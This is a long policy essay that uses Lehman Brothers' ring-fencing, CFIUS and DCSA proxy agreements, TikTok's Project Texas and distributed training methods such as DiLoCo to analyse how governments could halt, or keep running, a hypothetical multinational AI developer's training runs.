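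## What did national regulators do with the local parts of Lehman Brothers?

A government doesn't have to argue with a foreign parent company if it can take control of the company's local operations. Bank regulators use the term ring-fencing for keeping a group's local assets or operations out of the foreign parent's reach. Germany and Japan both ring-fenced the local parts of Lehman Brothers, one of America's four biggest investment banks, on the day it failed in September 2008.

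### One bank, thousands of companies

Lehman operated worldwide under one name but consisted of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, by Fleming and Sarkar, gives a narrower count of 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. Staff could make a trade in one Lehman company and record it in the books of another.

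The parent company in New York managed Lehman's cash. The main London company, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), reported assets of more than $450 billion in 2007 but did not control the bank accounts that held its money. Pearson (2008), in *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson*, told the English High Court that payments passed through accounts at the parent, which sent London the cash it needed each trading day. This let Lehman use spare money from one country to cover a shortage in another, but it also meant that London could not pay its bills without New York.

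### 15 September 2008

At 11 p.m. on Sunday 14 September, Lehman's parent company in New York told the London directors that it would send no more cash and was preparing to file for bankruptcy. At 7.56 the next morning, a judge put four of Lehman's London companies into administration, a procedure in which outside insolvency specialists run a failed company for its creditors. The parent company filed for bankruptcy in New York the same day.

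The London administrators, partners in the accounting firm PwC, had no cash. They had to raise $100 million in their first 48 hours, partly to pay the staff, according to *Untangling the mess* (Williams, 2011). They also demanded the return of about $8 billion that had apparently gone to New York before the collapse. Williams puts the amount that New York withheld on the Sunday lower, at $3 billion.

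In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin froze Lehman's local bank on the Monday. It barred the bank from making payments or disposing of assets, and let it accept money only from its debtors. The American and British failures had left the bank close to running out of money, and BaFin (2008) said it had to secure the bank's remaining assets.

The freeze trapped $1 billion that the London company had deposited at the German bank for its clients, which was half of all the client money it held, according to *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). BaFin had protected the German bank's creditors partly at the expense of the London company's clients. The administrators sued in December 2009 and did not reach a final settlement until March 2014.

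*PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal* reported that Japan's regulator stopped Lehman from removing assets from its Japanese unit. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the American brokerage enough money to stay open until Barclays could buy much of the business. The London brokerage had relied on its parent for cash and went into administration when it found no other source.

Fleming and Sarkar count more than 80 jurisdictions whose insolvency laws applied to Lehman's foreign companies. In 2009 the American side proposed a protocol for sharing information among the separate proceedings. InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* reported that Lehman companies in Germany, Japan, Hong Kong and several other places signed it, but that PwC, the administrator of the London company, refused. Lawyers for the London company said signing was not in its creditors' interests.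 City AM's *PwC in fight with US firms over Lehman* reported that PwC wanted to follow local rules.

### Why regulators kept local assets

A national regulator answers to local depositors, creditors and taxpayers. If it lets cash go to a struggling parent company abroad, those people may bear the loss, and no treaty obliges the parent's government to compensate them. The regulator also has very little time, because if it waits a day to see whether foreign regulators will cooperate, there may be nothing left to freeze.

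The Basel Committee's working group on cross-border failures could not agree on whether ring-fencing was good policy. Some members argued that the threat of it makes the home government deal with a bank's problems sooner, and that a local unit with its own resources is more likely to survive. Others replied that trapping money in one country can leave the group short elsewhere and cause further failures. BaFin imposed its freeze after Lehman's parent company had already failed, so the freeze did not cause the collapse, but one imposed a week earlier might have.

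The group did agree that regulators would probably ring-fence again. Regulators had done so even in countries with rules for dividing responsibility and a long history of cooperation. The Belgian-Dutch bank Fortis ran into trouble the same month Lehman failed. Belgian and Dutch supervisors knew each other well but disagreed about how urgent the situation was, and the rescue split Fortis largely along national lines.

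Governments did share the burden of rescuing Dexia, another cross-border bank. Belgium guaranteed 60.5 per cent of its new funding, France 36.5 per cent and Luxembourg 3 per cent, roughly in line with the stakes their institutional investors and public authorities held in the bank. Only three governments had to agree, and all three wanted Dexia to survive. Even so, it needed another rescue in 2011.

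### What stopped working

Once the London company was separate from New York, its administrators found how little of the business it could run alone.

Parts of the computer systems of Lehman's London company ran from the United States and India. The company used more than 2,000 software applications, and its administrators had to identify the 120 that were critical. Meanwhile, the American estate was selling the US brokerage business to Barclays. The London administrators raised concerns about the effect on shared technology and intellectual property, but the American court approved the sale.

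Most of the London company's staff were on loan from another Lehman company, which was also in administration. Others were employees of the American brokerage. The administrators needed these people to explain the trades, but competitors were offering them jobs. Selling the European and Middle Eastern investment banking and equities businesses to the Japanese bank Nomura saved about 2,400 jobs.

Nobody had reliably updated the London records since 11 September, and about 142,000 trades had failed. About 100 outside institutions held securities for the company or its clients, and most of them cut off the administrators' online access. The American brokerage, which held clients' US securities, was soon insolvent too. The administrators could not safely return a client's property until they knew where it was, who else had a claim to it and what the client owed other Lehman companies.

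A parent company can also cut off a local unit deliberately. One evening in October 2008, the Icelandic bank Kaupthing blocked access to its German branch's online accounts, and BaFin froze the branch the next day.

### Seventeen years

The London administrators first paid ordinary creditors in November 2012, at 25.2 pence in the pound. By April 2014 they had paid every accepted claim in full, and they later added interest at 8 per cent a year or more. Over the whole administration, they returned more than £23 billion to clients. The company had collected £27.8 billion by the time a judge ended the administration in October 2025 (Hildyard, 2025, *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration) & Ors, Re*).

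In October 2011, the London and American companies agreed in principle on their claims against each other. The American side dropped claims of about £4.5 billion and accepted a claim of about £1.3 billion from the London side. *After 14 years, Lehman Brothers' brokerage ends liquidation* (Stempel, 2022) reported that the American brokerage took 14 years to liquidate.

Full repayment came too late for hedge funds that had needed their money in 2008. *Wrapping Up Lehman* (The Hedge Fund Journal, 2009) reported that virtually all the assets of the London company's hedge-fund clients were still inaccessible nearly ten months after the collapse. Some funds told the administrators that they might not survive the delay.

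The parent's creditors did worse. Early estimates put their recovery at about 21 per cent of what they were owed, though they eventually received more. Fleming and Sarkar cite a disputed estimate that the sudden filing destroyed up to $75 billion of value. Lehman had avoided planning for bankruptcy because it thought planning would make bankruptcy more likely.

### Planning for the next failure

The Basel Committee's working group recommended what it called a middle ground. Regulators would assume ring-fencing was likely, make banks strong enough within each country to withstand it, and plan how to keep essential services running. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, turned similar ideas into international standards, the *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. Resolution means handling a failing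 bank outside ordinary bankruptcy.

Each of the largest banks now has a resolution plan, which identifies the services that must continue and the companies, systems and staff that provide them. Contracts for shared services should stay in force if the parent fails. Supervisors from a bank's home country and the main foreign countries where it operates meet in groups called colleges. Smaller crisis management groups prepare for a failure.

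Many of these plans use a single point of entry. Suppose a subsidiary in country B loses $5 billion. It passes the loss up to its parent in country A, and A's authorities impose it on the parent's shareholders and bondholders, if necessary by turning bonds into shares. The subsidiary stays open, and B's regulator doesn't need to seize it.

B's regulator has to trust A to do this, so the subsidiary is also given loss-absorbing funds beforehand. Under a 2015 standard, an important foreign subsidiary owes its parent debt that can be cancelled or turned into shares in a crisis. The amount is 75 to 90 per cent of the loss-absorbing funds the subsidiary would need as an independent group. If it would need $10 billion, B can count on $7.5 billion to $9 billion, and the parent can keep the rest for whichever subsidiary needs it.

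The 2011 standards still let a host country act alone to protect its financial stability if cooperation fails. But its laws should not require automatic action when another country intervenes, and it should consider the effects abroad before acting. Governments would probably not have accepted the standards without the right to act alone.

### Credit Suisse in 2023

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had a single-point-of-entry plan when customers withdrew huge sums in March 2023. The Swiss authorities did not use it. Over one weekend they arranged for UBS to buy the bank, backed the deal with public money and cancelled about 16 billion Swiss francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would have set off an international financial crisis.

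Later that year, the Financial Stability Board concluded that the plan could have worked, though it found legal problems with imposing losses on bondholders in other countries, particularly under American securities law. It also found that years of preparation had helped the Swiss, American and British authorities cooperate. No major foreign regulator froze the local part of Credit Suisse as BaFin had frozen Lehman's.

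That is an improvement on 2008, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to the planning. Foreign regulators had less reason to seize anything once a solvent buyer agreed to take over the whole bank. An AI developer under a halt order may have no such buyer, and a change of owner would not make a dangerous model safe.

### Cash, chips and weights

Chips are like cash in that the rest of the group can't use any that B keeps. If B took control of Pellworth's 25,000 chips there, the group would lose a quarter of its computing power. Staff are harder to keep, because even if B keeps a subsidiary open and pays its 3,000 researchers, they can resign, as Lehman's staff could.

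The argument that ring-fencing starves the group does not apply to model weights, because the parent still has its own copy if B's regulator secures one. But A, which wants the model stopped, has more to fear from B's copy than London had from BaFin's freeze, because the weights in B can run on a few chips, while the money frozen in Frankfurt sat idle.

Regulators can also take over a unit to keep it working. In October 2008, Britain closed Kaupthing's London subsidiary to new business and transferred its online savings accounts to another bank the same day. B could likewise install managers at Pellworth's subsidiary and order them to finish a training run. A subsidiary with its own chips, weights and money might last much longer than Lehman's London company did without cash from New York. Putting the subsidiary under government supervision before a crisis would make a takeover easier, and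 the parent might find it as hard to regain control as Nexperia's head office did.

The biggest difference from banking is in the governments' aims. Bank regulators in 2008 disagreed mainly about who should bear the losses, and none of them wanted disorder. No way of sharing losses will satisfy both A and B if one wants Pellworth's model stopped and the other wants it finished. The banking approach fits better when both governments accept that a halt may be necessary but each fears the other will use it to gain an advantage.

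### What a halt plan could contain

A and B could agree on a plan for Pellworth while neither was trying to stop it. Most of its terms have a counterpart in banking:

| In a bank's plan | In Pellworth's plan |
|---|---|
| Essential services and the companies behind them | Who employs each team, owns each group of chips, stores each copy of the weights and controls the log-ins; which hospitals use which models |
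| Shared services that continue in a crisis | Payroll, records and safety tools stay available in B, but training code does not |
| Funds already in the subsidiary | Enough money in B for 90 days of wages and electricity |
| Regular meetings of home and host supervisors | Named officials in A, B and C who can reach one another at any hour and rehearse a halt every year |
| Agreed first steps | Save a checkpoint, pause the run for three days and let inspectors from A and B examine the model |

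The reserve would need to be large. If each researcher in B costs $400,000 a year, 90 days of wages come to about $300 million. A would worry that this money could pay for defying a halt, so the plan might restrict it to wages, safety work and existing services. The checkpoint raises a similar problem, since whoever holds it can resume the run. The governments could encrypt it and split the key between them, but inspectors would need to confirm that no other usable copy existed.

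The plan would also have to specify what evidence triggers a pause, how quickly A must show it to B, and who decides when work resumes. Both governments would probably insist on keeping the right to act alone, as bank regulators did, but they could still promise to give notice first and to leave the checkpoint intact. As with the UBS settlement, the pause would need a firm basis in B's law. The Fortis rescue had a similar legal problem in December 2008, when a Brussels court suspended the sale of the Belgian bank because shareholders had not voted.

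An automatic three-day pause might be the easiest term to accept. Leaving all 100,000 of Pellworth's chips idle for three days, at $2 per chip per hour, would waste $14.4 million of computing, far less than the billions the company could lose if A and B each punished it for obeying the other. B would have more reason to object if the pause also covered a finished model that B's hospitals were using, so the plan could let that model keep running during the inspection.

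## Can a local unit be put under one government's control in advance?

A halt plan needs both governments to agree, but a government acting alone can make a foreign-owned company set up a separately run local unit while relations are still good. Officials then don't have to seize one overnight, the way BaFin seized Lehman's German bank. The United States has long required such units of foreign-owned defence contractors, and it spent two years negotiating a similar arrangement with TikTok. Putting local people in charge of the unit is fairly easy, but making it able to work without its parent's technology is much harder.

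### Conditions on a takeover

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller investments in them. It can attach conditions to a deal if no other law adequately addresses the security risk and officials can verify compliance.

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists the kinds of conditions the committee used in 2025, including keeping certain equipment and operations in the United States, separating computer networks, and getting the government's consent before moving stored data. Companies may also have to promise to keep supplying the American government for a set period. If a foreign state ordered the parent company to stop, that promise would work much like an order to continue.

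At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions. Its member agencies made 40 site visits that year, or about one for every six sets. CFIUS can fine a company that breaks its conditions, reopen the review or ask a court for an injunction, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. But in 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for making enforcement decisions.

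### The defence ladder

Stricter rules apply to companies that handle classified information. The Pentagon's security agency, DCSA, chooses among several agreements according to how much power the foreign owner has. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes them:

| Agreement | Foreign owner's position | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few shares to elect a director | Its shares and votes |
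| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a right to a board seat | Its seat |
| Special security agreement | Control of the company | Some board seats and a say in ordinary business |
| Proxy agreement | Control of the company | The shares, the dividends and a few major decisions |
| Voting trust | Control of the company | Much the same, but American trustees hold legal title to the shares |

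In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending its scrutiny of foreign ownership to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) estimates that this would affect tens of thousands of contractors. The proposal exempts commercial products and services, so it might not apply to a foreign-owned developer that sold the Pentagon its ordinary chatbot, but it would apply to one that built a special military model.

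### Inside a proxy agreement

The standard contract, DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, transfers the parent's votes to at least three proxy holders. They must be US citizens living in the United States, qualify for a security clearance and have no earlier ties to the company or its parent. The parent nominates the first three, subject to DCSA's approval, and the proxy holders choose their own successors. The parent can veto a candidate, but if it rejects three in a row, the third normally gets the seat once DCSA approves. The parent needs DCSA's permission to remove a proxy holder, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

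All the proxy holders join the company's board, and they can appoint or remove the other directors. Unlike a subsidiary's ordinary directors, they must put the American national interest ahead of the parent company's interests and may not take instructions from it. They must also report any attempt to influence them, so if the parent company emailed them an order to halt, they would have to forward it to the US government.

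The parent keeps control of a few major decisions. The proxy holders need its written approval to sell capital assets, merge or dissolve the company, file for bankruptcy, or mortgage assets for most purposes. They must also take any of these steps if the parent asks in writing and American law allows it. This could be a serious gap in a dispute over a halt. A parent under orders from its own government could not tell the unit to stop training a model, but it might tell the proxy holders to sell the data centre or dissolve the unit. A government that wanted to keep an AI unit running would have to remove the parent's power to require these steps.

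A proxy holder must approve every business visit between the two companies' staff in advance, wherever they meet, and the board's security committee can extend the rule to video and telephone calls. The unit logs the date, place, people and subjects of each visit, and DCSA can inspect the log. Social meetings require a written report afterwards. The companies may not share premises, and they need DCSA's approval to share employees. A network plan shows which systems the companies share and which ones the parent cannot access.

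The proxy holders also hire an independent auditor to examine the accounts each year, and the parent receives the results with any protected information removed. DCSA gets an annual compliance report and meets the proxy holders and the parent to discuss it. If the company seriously breaks the agreement, it can lose its security clearance, its classified contracts and the right to bid for government work. An AI developer that did no government work would have little reason to sign, so a government would need another law to make it do so.

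The agreement does not require the company to write its own software. The company may use the parent's technology on classified contracts if its managers notify the government customer. A parent can therefore lose its votes and still supply the product the unit depends on.

### Project Texas

TikTok tried to separate its technology as well as its management. American officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind the American app. ByteDance challenged the order in court, and in 2021 and 2022 it negotiated with the Biden administration over an alternative, known as Project Texas.

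D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) describes ByteDance's final proposal, of August 2022:

- A separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would protect American users' data, and the US government would approve its key managers.
- Oracle, an American software company, would store the data in the United States and inspect the app's source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos.
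- The government could, in certain circumstances, order TikTok to shut down the American platform. TikTok called this power a "kill switch".

With the kill switch, TikTok was offering to accept a halt order before any government had issued one. It began carrying out parts of the plan without waiting for approval, and had reportedly spent about $1.5 billion on it by early 2023.

The government rejected the proposal because some American data would still have gone to China and ByteDance would still have had some control over the American app. Officials did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises and doubted that they could catch it breaking them. According to the government's evidence, the source code had two billion lines, Oracle expected to need three years to review it, and engineers in China were continually changing the algorithm. The kill switch would not have solved this problem, because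 officials would have had to notice secret manipulation before they knew to use the switch.

To show that a sale was impossible, TikTok's own witnesses described the app as "highly integrated" with ByteDance, which made it hard to argue that the American unit was independent. *Brief of National Security Professors Aaronson, Edgar, and Klein as Amicus Curiae* (2024) defended the proposed safeguards as unprecedented. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the safeguards would reduce the risk, but it deferred to the government's judgment that only a sale would reduce it enough.

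### The joint venture

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to force that sale. From 19 January 2025, companies in the United States could not distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless the president found that it was no longer under Chinese control. The sale also had to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm, according to the Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The justices unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok went dark in the United States for less than a day, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

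China could obstruct the sale, because its export controls cover personalised recommendation technology. CBS News reported that the Chinese government vowed to block a sale of the algorithm. ByteDance could have obeyed both countries by closing the American app, so it did not face a conflict in the strict sense. But it would have lost a platform with 170 million American users.

ByteDance and a group of investors completed a compromise on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each own 15 per cent of a new joint venture. Affiliates of some ByteDance investors own 30.1 per cent, according to TechInformed, and other new investors own 5 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent at which the 2024 law treats a company as foreign-controlled. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reported that seven directors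 oversee the venture.

| Part of the American business | Who controls it now |
|---|---|
| Users' data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on American data |
| Checks on source code | The joint venture and Oracle |
| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising and online shopping | TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns |

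Fortune (2026) noted that the venture largely follows Project Texas, except that ByteDance no longer owns the American unit outright. *What you should know about the owners of US TikTok* describes the licence, which is hard to reconcile with the law's ban on cooperation over the algorithm. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did. *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks* (Belanger, 2026) reported that it remained unclear whether the deal met Congress's security concerns. CFIUS's definition of control (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*) includes power that comes from contracts, so under that test the terms of the licence could matter more than ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake.

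The American government could now send a halt order to a mostly American-owned company whose data and algorithm are in Oracle's cloud. A Chinese order to ByteDance to withdraw the licence would be a harder test of this arrangement. The venture could probably keep running the version it has, but it might be sued and get no more improvements from ByteDance.

### British conditions and European clouds

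British ministers can impose similar conditions under the National Security and Investment Act. In May 2024 they approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone UK and Three, the latter owned by the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison. They required the merged company to set up a national security committee to oversee its sensitive work.

In the rest of Europe, governments worried about American control have turned to sovereign clouds, computing services meant to keep data and operations under local control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the service can keep working if cut off from the rest of the world, and that its European staff have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it. An AI developer's local unit would need similar arrangements to keep running after a foreign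 halt order. But Amazon owns the subsidiaries, so the American government can still put pressure on the parent company, as it can on Microsoft over its servers in France.

Other sovereign clouds also have European owners. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud software from its own data centres. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud does the same in Germany. Microsoft owns no shares in either company, but an American export ban could stop it from sending them updates, and cloud software becomes unsafe without security fixes.

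In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced an AI service for German public bodies that would run on Delos Cloud, with plans for 4,000 AI chips. Those chips could run a finished model for many users, but by Barnett's estimate they are too few for frontier training. An order like Lutnick's could make even the finished model unavailable if OpenAI kept the weights out of Delos's control.

### What the unit would need

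A unit needs much less independence to obey its own government's halt than to keep working after a foreign government orders it to stop.

| | To obey a local halt | To survive a foreign halt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few engineers who can shut down the machines | Researchers, engineers and security staff who can manage without head office |
| Passwords | Local accounts that head office can't override | The same, for every system the work uses |
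| Weights | Control over the local copies | A complete, recent copy, with the code and data needed to use it |
| Chips | Access to the power switch | Enough working chips, electricity and spare parts |
| Updates | None | Security fixes and eventually new models |

To survive a foreign halt, a local unit has to be almost a complete AI company, and it will slowly fall behind if it can't develop new models itself. An old model might be adequate for hospitals for years, but a unit that defends computer networks against the newest AI systems might need a replacement within months.

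### The cost to Pellworth

The Pellworth group has 100,000 chips for 4,000 researchers, or 25 each. If B put Pellworth Research Ltd. under a proxy board and forbade it to share chips with the rest of the group, the 3,000 researchers in B would have about 8 chips each, and the 1,000 in A would have 75 each. The parent would have more chips than its researchers could easily use, and the subsidiary would have too few.

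B could be less strict, since the American agreement allows joint research if a majority of the security committee approves. Cooperation would still be slow, because under that agreement a proxy holder can take up to six days to answer a visit request. If B applied the same rule to video calls, a scientist there might wait most of a week to ask a colleague in A why an experiment had failed. FindLaw's *Foreign Acquisitions of Defense Contractors* says that combining engineering work under such restrictions is one of the most challenging parts of these deals.

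A cheaper option is to prepare for a separation without carrying it out. The researchers would keep sharing chips and code, and B would approve proxy holders who would take over the parent's votes only if a foreign government issued an order affecting the unit. Each month the parent would deposit a copy of its latest weights and code in B. B's government, like the American officials who studied TikTok, could not be sure what was hidden in the parent's software, such as a way for head office to switch it off. It could get some reassurance by disconnecting the unit from the group for a week every year and checking that everything still worked.

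A would dislike this arrangement because a well-prepared unit in B could ignore A's halt orders. A might use export controls to stop the monthly copies long before it had any reason to order a halt. Pellworth could try to satisfy both governments by depositing only the models it had already released. B's hospitals would then keep their service during a dispute, but the subsidiary would not receive a checkpoint of the model in training.

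## What happens to a training run in several countries when one site stops?

Developers usually spread training over several data centres by giving each one a copy of the whole model. So if chips in B are already helping to train a model, B probably has a nearly current copy of it, whether or not the parent has deposited one there. When one site stops, the others can normally continue more slowly. A halt order therefore only slows the run, unless the state that issues it also has something the other sites can't replace.

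### How several sites train one model

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data, calculate a small correction to every weight in the model, and apply the corrections. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

In data parallelism, each site has its own copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The sites then exchange corrections to the model, average them and apply the average, so the copies stay identical. Engineers call this synchronous training because no site can start the next step until every site has sent its corrections. Inside each data centre, developers also split the model among chips, which requires much faster connections.

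The difficulty is the amount of data. For a model with one trillion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries one terabit per second. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI allowed about 5 seconds of computing per step for a much larger hypothetical run. If Pellworth's sites computed for 5 seconds and then spent 16 exchanging corrections, a run that needs 100 days of computing would take 420 days.

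One remedy is a faster link. According to Epoch AI, one transatlantic cable has a capacity of 200 terabits per second, which would carry the same corrections in 0.08 seconds. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 km of optical fibre in 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI concluded that a developer could spread a synchronous run over 23 American sites and lengthen it by at most 5 per cent, using a network that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the data centres. The calculation does not depend on the sites being in one country.

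The other remedy is to exchange corrections less often. If the sites exchange them once every 500 steps, the 16 seconds average out to 0.03 seconds a step, and the 100-day run takes about 15 hours longer.

### Inner and outer steps

Sites that exchange corrections so rarely need a different way to combine their work. In 2023, researchers introduced one called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works like this:

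1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone on its own data for up to 500 "inner" steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones, which shows how far training has moved its copy.
3. The sites average these differences and use the result to make one "outer" step, a single large correction to the shared weights.
4. Every site takes the new shared weights and begins again.

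For M sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ), where θ is the old shared weights and θₘ is the new weights at site m. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites finish at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ is 0.08, and simple averaging would move the shared weight to 0.92. DiLoCo adds momentum, which pushes the weight further if earlier outer steps went the same way. Adding momentum produces much better models than simple averaging.

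In the original method, the sites still had to wait for one another at each outer step. A Google team removed this wait in April 2026 with the method described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without pausing and sends one part of the model at every step to a coordinating program, the synchroniser. The synchroniser combines whatever has arrived, even if it comes from only one learner.

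The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. A synchronous run that could drop its failed chips spent 58 per cent of its capacity on useful training, compared with 88 per cent for a run with eight independent learners.

Researchers disagree about how much these methods reduce quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites results in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the computing power. Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss with eight learners, but the largest model in their paper had 9 billion weights. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Douillard (2026) reports that the same research group trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *DiLoCoX*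 (2025) proposes a similar method for models of more than 100 billion weights. All of these models are well short of a trillion weights. The losses may shrink at that size, since *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, reports research in which DiLoCo compared better with ordinary training as models grew.

### Has a frontier run crossed a border?

Google has published the most about training at several sites. It trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in multiple data centres that exchanged updates to the model at every training step, according to the technical report *Gemini* (2023). *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained that generation the same way, on several groups of 8,960 chips each. Neither report gives the data centres' locations, but Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 sites as nearby buildings.

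Other companies have linked their data centres too. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to the online notes *multicluster training*. Microsoft is connecting large data centres in different regions so that customers can use them for one training job. NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres, which Epoch AI says were 1,000 km apart, roughly the distance from London to Berlin.

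No developer has publicly reported a frontier pretraining run that crossed a national border. One could have happened, because developers keep locations secret, and the equipment is increasingly suited to it. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*, wrote that Google can now join more than a million of its chips at multiple sites into one training cluster, but Google has not said that it trained a model this way across countries. In Europe, RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* treats a shared frontier run as something to prepare for, and recommends that the EU first assess its cross-border fibre.

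Much smaller runs have spanned several countries. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 groups of machines across three continents. Thirty providers joined and left during the run, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect enables sovereign AI deployments*. The groups worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes combining their results. Other developers have trained larger models over the internet, including Nous Research's 40-billion-weight Consilience and Covenant AI's 72-billion-weight model.

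At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed pretraining runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train a frontier model. It doubted that they would catch up this decade, although their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year. These runs show that training can continue after losing participants in several countries, but they had no single owner whom a government could order to stop.

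### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Pretraining is the hard case because every site has to contribute to the same set of weights. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computing can go into producing attempts, and the machines doing this don't need to exchange corrections. They send back finished text and collect newer weights from time to time, and they can work with a copy of the model that is two to five training steps out of date.

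Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way, using more than 800 groups of machines. The machines producing attempts did about four times as much computing as those updating the weights.

A site's share of the chips is therefore a poor guide to its importance at this stage. Suppose Pellworth uses 80,000 chips to produce attempts and 20,000 to update the weights. If the 20,000 are in A and all of B's chips produce attempts, a halt in B cuts the supply of attempts by 31 per cent. If the 20,000 are in B, the same halt stops all learning at once. The three-quarters of the group's chips that are abroad keep working, but their output is useless until another site takes over the updating.

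An export ban could also stop the work of a site the order doesn't mention. If A forbids Pellworth to send new weights to B, the chips in B can keep producing attempts, but after a few steps the model version there will be too old for its attempts to be much use for training.

### The moment one site stops

Suppose Pellworth is pretraining a model in all three states and officials in B have the chips there switched off. In a synchronous run, the other sites finish their part of the current step and then sit idle because B's corrections never arrive. Training resumes once software or an engineer removes B from the run.

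When a group of chips failed during the *Gemini 2.5* run, Google's system automatically dropped it within tens of seconds and carried on at about 97 per cent of normal throughput while the group recovered. Earlier systems had waited ten minutes or more for replacements. Failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the chips still spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing. A similar measure for the first Gemini, on a smaller scale, was 97 per cent, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026).

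Losing all the chips in a country is a much bigger change than losing one group of them, so a halt might well be one of the rare cases in which the automatic system fails. Such cases caused about half of the lost time in the Gemini 2.5 run. If the system did fail, engineers would have to restart from a checkpoint at another site, but even a day's delay would matter little in a run of several months.

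With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites would keep training. Douillard reports that in tests, training continued when entire learners dropped out, and they rejoined the run when they came back. Pellworth would lose only the work that B had not yet shared. At 5 seconds a step, that is at most 42 minutes if the sites combine their results every 500 steps, and about 2 minutes if they refresh each part of the model every 24 steps, as Google's team did.

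These tests simulate failures in which machines soon return, while a halt order might keep a site offline for months. The longer outage would affect when the run finishes more than whether it can continue.

B's halt would do more damage in two situations. The first is a run that splits the model itself between countries. The company Pluralis Research has trained models this way, with different layers on different machines. If B had the only copy of some layers, the rest of the model would be useless without them, and Pellworth would have to train replacements. The second is a run that uses data that cannot leave B, such as hospital records. The remaining sites could finish the run, but the model would learn nothing more from those records.

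### The arithmetic of a lost site

If a site with a share s of the computing power leaves, the run slows to 1 − s of its old speed and the remaining time grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Suppose Pellworth's run has 60 days left when the orders arrive. The table assumes that the remaining sites have everything they need and take over the missing site's share of the data, and that Pellworth adds no chips.

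| Where chips stop | Chips still training | Remaining time multiplied by | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100,000 | 1 | 60 |
| C | 85,000 | 1.18 | 71 |
| B | 75,000 | 1.33 | 80 |
| B and C | 60,000 | 1.67 | 100 |
| A | 40,000 | 2.5 | 150 |
| A and C | 25,000 | 4 | 240 |

B's halt delays the model by 20 days. That might give the governments time to negotiate, but it would not stop the developer from finishing the model.

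A temporary halt has even less effect on the run. If a site stops for d days and then rejoins, the run finishes s × d days late. A 30-day halt in B would delay Pellworth's run by seven and a half days. If the three-day safety pause in Pellworth's halt plan applied only in B, it would delay the run by 18 hours.

### Which state can end the run?

C can only slow the run, since it has few of the chips and none of Pellworth's staff. C could end the run only if Pellworth had carelessly left its sole checkpoint there.

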